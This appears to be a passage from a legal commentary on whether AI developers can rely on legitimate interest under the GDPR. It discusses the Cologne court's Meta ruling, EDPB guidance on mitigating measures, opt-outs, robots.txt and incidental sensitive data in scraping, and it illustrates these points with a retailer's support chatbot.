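Meta's plan to train AI on European users' posts helped to prompt the opinion. In June 2024, the company announced that it would train its language model on data from adult users in the EU from 26 June. It postponed the training after the Irish authority, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) and others raised concerns. The Irish authority then requested the opinion, according to a later judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, published by the consumer association, which was a party to the case.

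In April 2025, Meta announced that on 27 May it would start using adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram unless they objected. Heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the consumer association sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May. The association argued, among other things, that Meta had not demonstrated a legitimate interest, according to *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

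The Irish authority published its position in May 2025, shortly before the training began. It had made recommendations to Meta and did not prohibit the plan, but it required Meta to report on the safeguards by October. Facultas (2025) reports that the authority considered the plan lawful, although a decision not to intervene is weaker than a finding that the processing passes the test. Accounts of the Hamburg authority's view conflict. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, cited press reports that the authority wanted to stop Meta from training on data about people in Germany for at least three months. Facultas reports that the authority told the court at the hearing on 22 May that the plan was legally unobjectionable.

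The Cologne court rejected the application on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). According to the news report *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, the court accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose (step one) and found that Meta could not achieve it by less intrusive means (step two). Freshfields (2025), a law firm that has acted for Meta in another case, finds the ruling convincing and says the court's three-part test is in line with the opinion.

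At step three, the court found in Meta's favour because the posts were public and Meta had put safeguards in place. It acknowledged that the training involved large amounts of data, including sensitive data and data about third parties and minors, but found that Meta's measures were effective and substantially reduced the interference (quoted by another law firm, Loschelder, 2025). Mondaq reports that the court also noted that Meta had announced the processing in 2024, had told users about their right to object and would not start before the end of May 2025. On this reasoning, users had known for almost a year what might happen to their public posts and had been able to object.

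This is more persuasive for new posts than for old ones. Someone who posted publicly in early 2025 could have known about Meta's plans, unlike someone who posted in 2012. The announcement gave the earlier poster only a chance to object or delete the post before training. That chance reduces the harm, but it doesn't show that the person expected AI training when they posted.

Critics also doubt that many users had a real chance to object. The blog post *Meta darf, dixit Köln* (2025) reports that none of four relatives asked, all users of both platforms, knew about the option. Finding the setting then took a tedious number of clicks. Four relatives are too few to generalize from, but if most users were equally unaware, the court gave the announcement too much weight. People without accounts were in an even weaker position, because they could appear in other people's posts without any notice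 from Meta.

Loschelder objects that the court weighed sensitive data in the balancing test, although such data need an Article 9 exception. The court's full reasons, published later, do address Article 9. According to heise's *Cologne ruling*, the judges held that users manifestly make sensitive information about themselves public when they put it in a public account or post, since the average user must know that anyone can see it. For sensitive data about third parties, the judges held that Article 9's prohibition applies only once the person concerned asks for removal, though they were not entirely sure.

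The EDPB's 2026 draft is stricter on this last point, though it covers scraping and not a company's use of its own data. Under the draft, a limited form of the prohibition may apply to special categories of data that a developer collects incidentally. But the developer must try to filter out such data beforehand and delete any it finds afterwards, without waiting for a request.

The Cologne ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. PwC Deutschland's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025) notes that it is final as an interim decision, but that main proceedings could end differently. In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected another urgent application against Meta, from a consumer organisation in another member state. PPC Land (2025) published that ruling in English. The court found no urgency,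 so the decision adds little on the balancing test.

### Private messages

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission took a much firmer line on private communications, stating that training on them does not comply with the GDPR. It called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". Several technology companies had planned to train models on data from private messages, obtained through AI agents that users can connect to their email and messaging accounts. After talks with the regulator, the companies committed not to do so.

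The statement does not set out a three-step analysis or mention legitimate interest, so it is unclear whether the training fails because it is unnecessary, because people's rights override the companies' interest, or for some other reason. The factors in the opinion would support the authority's conclusion at step three. Private messages can contain some of the most personal information. The people who write to an agent's user probably don't know about the agent, and the user can't agree to the training on their behalf.

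The authority states its conclusion as a general rule, whereas the opinion requires a case-by-case assessment. Read literally, the statement would also rule out training a spam filter on email, even though such a filter protects recipients and many of them expect one. The authority was responding to companies' plans for agents and similar tools, so it may not have had spam filters in mind. Those plans clearly differ from the Cologne case, in which Meta's training data also included information about people who had no dealings with the company, but came from posts that anyone could already read.

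## Mitigating measures, opt-outs and web scraping

Under paragraph 96 of the opinion, a controller whose interest seems too weak to pass the balancing test may add mitigating measures that limit the impact on data subjects, so that their interests no longer override the controller's. The EDPB expects controllers to tailor these measures to the circumstances and to the intended use of the model.

### What earns credit

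Under paragraph 97 of the Opinion, measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as mitigating measures. According to an article in the National Law Review, this is because the balancing test presupposes that those measures are in place. For example, a company cannot count securing its training data against theft, because the law requires that of everyone.

The same measure can be compulsory for one controller and voluntary for another (paragraph 98). A useful way to tell which is to ask whether the controller gives up something it could lawfully have kept. Leaving out the 1.7 million chats that failed the necessity test does not count in the retailer's favour. Also leaving out chats in which customers describe money troubles should count, because those chats would help the chatbot answer questions about payments and the retailer could have defended using them at step two.

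The exclusion has been less certain since November 2026, because Wery reads the final 2024 guidelines as counting required safeguards too. The two positions may be closer than they look, because when the EDPB discusses the likelihood of harm in paragraph 90 of the opinion, it counts the safeguards in place without excluding required ones. A working filter makes a leak less likely whether or not the law requires it. On a sensible reading, every working safeguard reduces the impact, but a controller can't present ordinary compliance as a concession. In paragraph 65 of the July 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB still repeats the stricter rule and cites the old version of the 2024 guidelines for it, so it may have to revise that passage.

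### What the measures do

As a mitigating measure, a developer can mask names and email addresses in the training data or replace them with fake ones. The EDPB considers this particularly suitable where the content doesn't depend on the real names and addresses, as in training language models. For example, a model can learn the same things from a complaint about a late delivery if the customer's name is replaced.

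Pseudonymisation can also stop a developer from combining records about the same person. If the retailer gives every chat its own random code, nobody can use the codes to assemble ten years of one customer's complaints. This may be unsuitable where a developer reasonably needs to gather different data about one person, as with the threat detector.

Other measures give people more control. A delay between collection and training leaves them time to exercise their rights, though this does little for people who don't know their data was collected. A controller can also agree to erase data even when none of the grounds in Article 17(1) GDPR applies, for instance if someone is embarrassed by an old post.

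After training, a controller can let people report that the model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce it. Someone might submit the prompt that made a chatbot print their phone number, for example. The developer can then repeat the prompt and look for an unlearning technique, which makes a trained model forget particular data. This helps only people who discover the leak, and most will never try the right prompt.

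Developers can also publish more than the GDPR requires, such as their collection criteria and details of all their datasets. The EDPB suggests media campaigns, emails, annual transparency reports and model cards, which are short standardised descriptions of a model. Authorities should also consider whether the controller has published its balancing test (paragraph 108). Publishing the test is probably more useful than a media campaign, because critics can check the reasoning.

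Once a model is in use, output filters can block answers that contain personal data. Paragraph 107 also mentions watermarks on AI-generated content, to limit misuse, and techniques meant to suppress personal data after training. A filter is usually part of the system around the model, so if a developer releases the model itself for download, others can run it without the filter. An authority should therefore give such a developer little credit for having one.

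### The right to object and the opt-out

When someone objects under Article 21 GDPR on grounds relating to their own situation, the controller must stop processing their data unless it needs the data for legal claims or demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. A woman hiding from a violent former partner could object to training on posts that reveal where she lives, and she would have a much stronger case than someone who just dislikes AI companies.

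The unconditional opt-out in paragraph 102 would serve both of them, because nobody has to give a reason. For web scraping, the Opinion suggests in paragraph 106 an opt-out list on which people can object to the collection of their data from particular websites, even before it starts. This opt-out is conditional, because footnote 80 lets the controller refuse an entry on the same compelling grounds as in Article 21.

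| | Right to object (Article 21) | Unconditional opt-out (paragraph 102) | Scraping opt-out list (paragraph 106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the controller offer it? | Yes, if it relies on legitimate interest | No | No |
| Do people need a reason? | Yes, from their own situation | No | The opinion mentions none |
| Can the controller refuse? | Yes, on compelling grounds or for legal claims | No | Yes, on the same grounds |
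| When can people use it? | At any time | Before the processing starts | Before or after collection |

Refusing opt-outs makes sense for some models, such as the threat detector, because the people breaking into accounts could otherwise opt out too. Compelling grounds for keeping one person's posts in a language model's training data are harder to imagine, since removing the posts would barely affect the model. In its draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB describes the same list without repeating the footnote.

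The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) reminds people of "their right to opt-out of AI model training". This is broader than the conditional right to object that Article 21 of the GDPR guarantees when a company relies on legitimate interest. Anything wider depends on what the company offers. If the Digital Omnibus required companies to offer an unconditional right to object, as the European Commission proposed, they could no longer count it as a voluntary mitigating measure under paragraph 97 of the Opinion.

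Opt-outs work best when a company can contact the people concerned. When data is scraped, people have to find out that the scraper exists before they can opt out, and repeat this for every other developer. They also have to identify themselves on each site. Someone who writes about their divorce under one username and their job under another would have to give both names to a company they have never dealt with, which would let it link the two accounts. An opt-out list also doesn't easily cover what other people write about them. Much of this burden stays with the individual because, as the EDPB notes in paragraph 29 of the draft, the GDPR does not oblige a controller to collect extra information just to identify people for compliance purposes.

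The timing of an opt-out also matters, because developers cannot easily remove data from a trained model. An objection made after training may only keep the data out of the next version. Authorities should therefore ask how many people saw the notice in time and how many opted out. If very few did, they may not have minded or may never have heard of the option, and the developer should have evidence of which.

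### Limits on what scrapers collect

Because scraping affects so many people who don't know about it, the EDPB lists specific measures in paragraph 105. A scraper can leave out publications that might expose people to abuse, prejudice or physical harm, and avoid websites on particularly sensitive subjects. It can also limit collection by date and respect clear objections to scraping for AI training, such as those in a website's robots.txt or ai.txt file.

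A developer might exclude posts more than ten years old because their writers could hardly have foreseen AI training. Whether this counts as a mitigating measure depends on the developer's purpose. The retailer may have no use for old posts about discontinued dishwashers, for example, in which case the necessity test in step two already requires it to leave them out.

In paragraph 66 of the draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB also suggests excluding data that a visitor can see only after logging in, and data that are open to everyone but that people can't reasonably know are accessible. For instance, a social network may send a scraper timestamps or access statistics that an ordinary visitor never sees. Another example is a person's name and address in an online directory that anyone can search.

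### What changed for robots.txt

In the opinion, respecting robots.txt is a possible mitigating measure, unless the necessity test already requires it. The EDPB moves it to data minimisation in paragraph 37 of the 2026 draft, where it says that before collecting anything, the controller should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures. The draft's list of mitigating measures doesn't include it. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, describes a four-page summary of the draft that also gives developers steps for data minimisation.

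Under the opinion, a developer that respected robots.txt could cite this in its favour, while one that ignored the file could still hope to pass because of other safeguards. Under the draft, respecting robots.txt is merely a requirement and earns the developer no credit. A developer that ignored it has probably breached the data minimisation principle, and an opt-out or an output filter won't remedy that breach.

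Respecting the file still helps indirectly, because it excludes data about people whose platform had promised to block scrapers, as in Example 5. If Wery is right about the final 2024 guidelines, respecting it may also count directly again, at least in part.

Data minimisation is an odd basis for the rule against scraping websites whose owners object. The principle concerns whether the developer needs the data, and a forum post about a leaking dishwasher is just as useful when the forum's owner objects. People's reasonable expectations explain the rule better.

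In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Zyte's legal chief, Sally-Anne Hinfey, argues that turning robots.txt, a 30-year-old web standard, into a legal barrier will disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has a stake in this because it sells scraping tools, but her concern about monopolies is plausible. A large platform could use the file to shut out rivals while training on its users' posts itself. But letting scrapers ignore the file would not give those users any more say over how their posts are used.

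### A voice tool that fails and a text model that passes

The draft contains two examples of how safeguards affect the outcome. In Example 6, an organisation collects large numbers of publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator. It takes no additional measures to protect the training data or limit unlawful or malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest.

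The developer in Example 7 builds a generative text model. It uses only freely accessible sources in which the data subjects have manifestly made the content public, and excludes copyright material whose owners have objected to text and data mining. It limits memorisation and harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights where it can reidentify them, and names its sources in its privacy policy. In this case, the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

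The examples differ in too many ways to show which safeguards matter most. A voice generator can help criminals impersonate people, so it might need stronger protection than a text model with the same precautions. Example 7 is also stricter than it looks, because a developer that scraped ordinary forums and news sites would not meet its description. Those sites contain many remarks about people that someone else published.

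One of the safeguards in Example 7, naming the sources, is also hard to reconcile with the rule against giving credit for compulsory measures. Paragraph 30 of the same draft already requires developers to name their sources in their public notice when they can't inform people individually. The EDPB nevertheless includes this safeguard among the facts that lead to a favourable result, which fits the more generous approach Wery finds in the final 2024 guidelines.

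Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the copyright condition covers matters that belong to the civil courts and the EU's AI Office, which supervises text-and-data-mining opt-outs for general-purpose models under the AI Act. A data protection authority could still consider a developer's copyright precautions without ruling on infringement.

### Sensitive data collected by accident

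Even a careful scraper will collect some special categories of data. For these, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing such data applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the ban applies to the links that appear when someone searches for a person's name, and the search engine checks those links when that person makes a request.

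The EDPB considers that this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training if the developer shows that four conditions hold:

- the processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
- the developer processes special categories of data only incidentally and residually, and never on purpose;
- it is difficult or impossible to assess whether the scraped data include them, and therefore to prevent their collection;
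- the developer takes the measures within its power to prevent their dissemination.

Those measures cover the whole life of the model. Besides filtering out and deleting sensitive data, the developer must act on plausible requests from data subjects, test whether attackers can extract such data, filter the model's outputs and keep monitoring them after release. The developer must also check the measures regularly and show that they work.

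The retailer might avoid health forums and filter for medical terms, but still collect a remark in a dishwasher thread that a neighbour "has to inject before meals". The EDPB has this kind of accidental collection in mind. The retailer could not rely on *GC and Others* if it had scraped a diabetes forum on purpose.

### Too little or too much?

The American privacy group EPIC told the EDPB in October 2026 that the draft should be firmer about when developers cannot lawfully scrape for AI training, "which is nearly always". It also objected that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape for general resale. In those cases, nobody would apply the recommended checks before collecting the data, even though it may later be used to train a model.

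The best reply to the first point is that the EDPB cannot turn a case-by-case test into a near-total ban, though it could add more examples, like the voice generator, of scraping that fails the test. The GDPR still applies to brokers, and the draft covers a developer that reuses a dataset someone else has scraped. That developer can filter the data on receipt but can't undo the collection, so EPIC has identified a real gap.

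Privacy World makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the EDPB asks developers to set precise criteria for data they can't examine until they have scraped it. The EDPB also accepts that developers cannot easily delete what a model has learned, yet lets them satisfy the balancing test with filters that only keep the data out of the model's output. The blog concludes that developers will end up proving their diligence rather than how much they reduced the interference with people's rights.

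The complaint about knowledge is the weaker one. A developer can't read a billion pages in advance, but it can decide not to crawl dating sites. If it follows every link, its ignorance of what it collects is partly its own choice. Much of the harm people fear comes from disclosure, so a filter that prevents disclosure reduces that harm. The developer can measure the effect by trying to extract personal data with and without the filter. An authority that asked for these results would be judging the filter's effect as well as the developer's diligence, though the person would still have lost control over the data.

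Privacy World is more persuasive on *GC and Others*. A search engine can verifiably remove a link for one person on request, and a model's developer has no equivalent. The EDPB in effect responds by demanding more precautions at every other stage. The comparison between search engines and AI developers works fairly well for collection, since neither a search engine nor a scraper can check every page beforehand. It works much less well for a trained model that still contains someone's diagnosis, and the Court might accept the comparison for collection but reject it for the trained model.

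An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers major changes to the draft's structure unlikely in the final version.

### The support chatbot with safeguards

Masking the names in the retailer's 300,000 chats counts for little as a mitigating measure, because the necessity test already required it and it doesn't make customers any more likely to expect the training.

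Suppose the retailer emails the customers eight weeks before training, with a link to opt out without giving a reason. It leaves out chats about missed instalments and chats from former customers whose email addresses no longer work. After training, the retailer gives the chatbot the openings of 1,000 training chats to see whether the chatbot completes them with private details. The retailer then adds an output filter, repeats the test and publishes the results with its balancing test.

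The email gives customers a real chance to refuse before the training. If the second test reveals few private details, the training would very probably pass. If some customers opt out, losing their chats would hardly make the chatbot worse.

If the chatbot answers just as well without the scraped forum posts, using them fails the necessity test, and mitigating measures at step three cannot change that. If the posts do add something, such as faults that customers never report to the shop, the retailer would have to leave out forums that object to scraping and should also remove usernames and avoid pages behind a login. An opt-out list would add little protection, because few people who post on an appliance forum would think to look for one on a shop's website.
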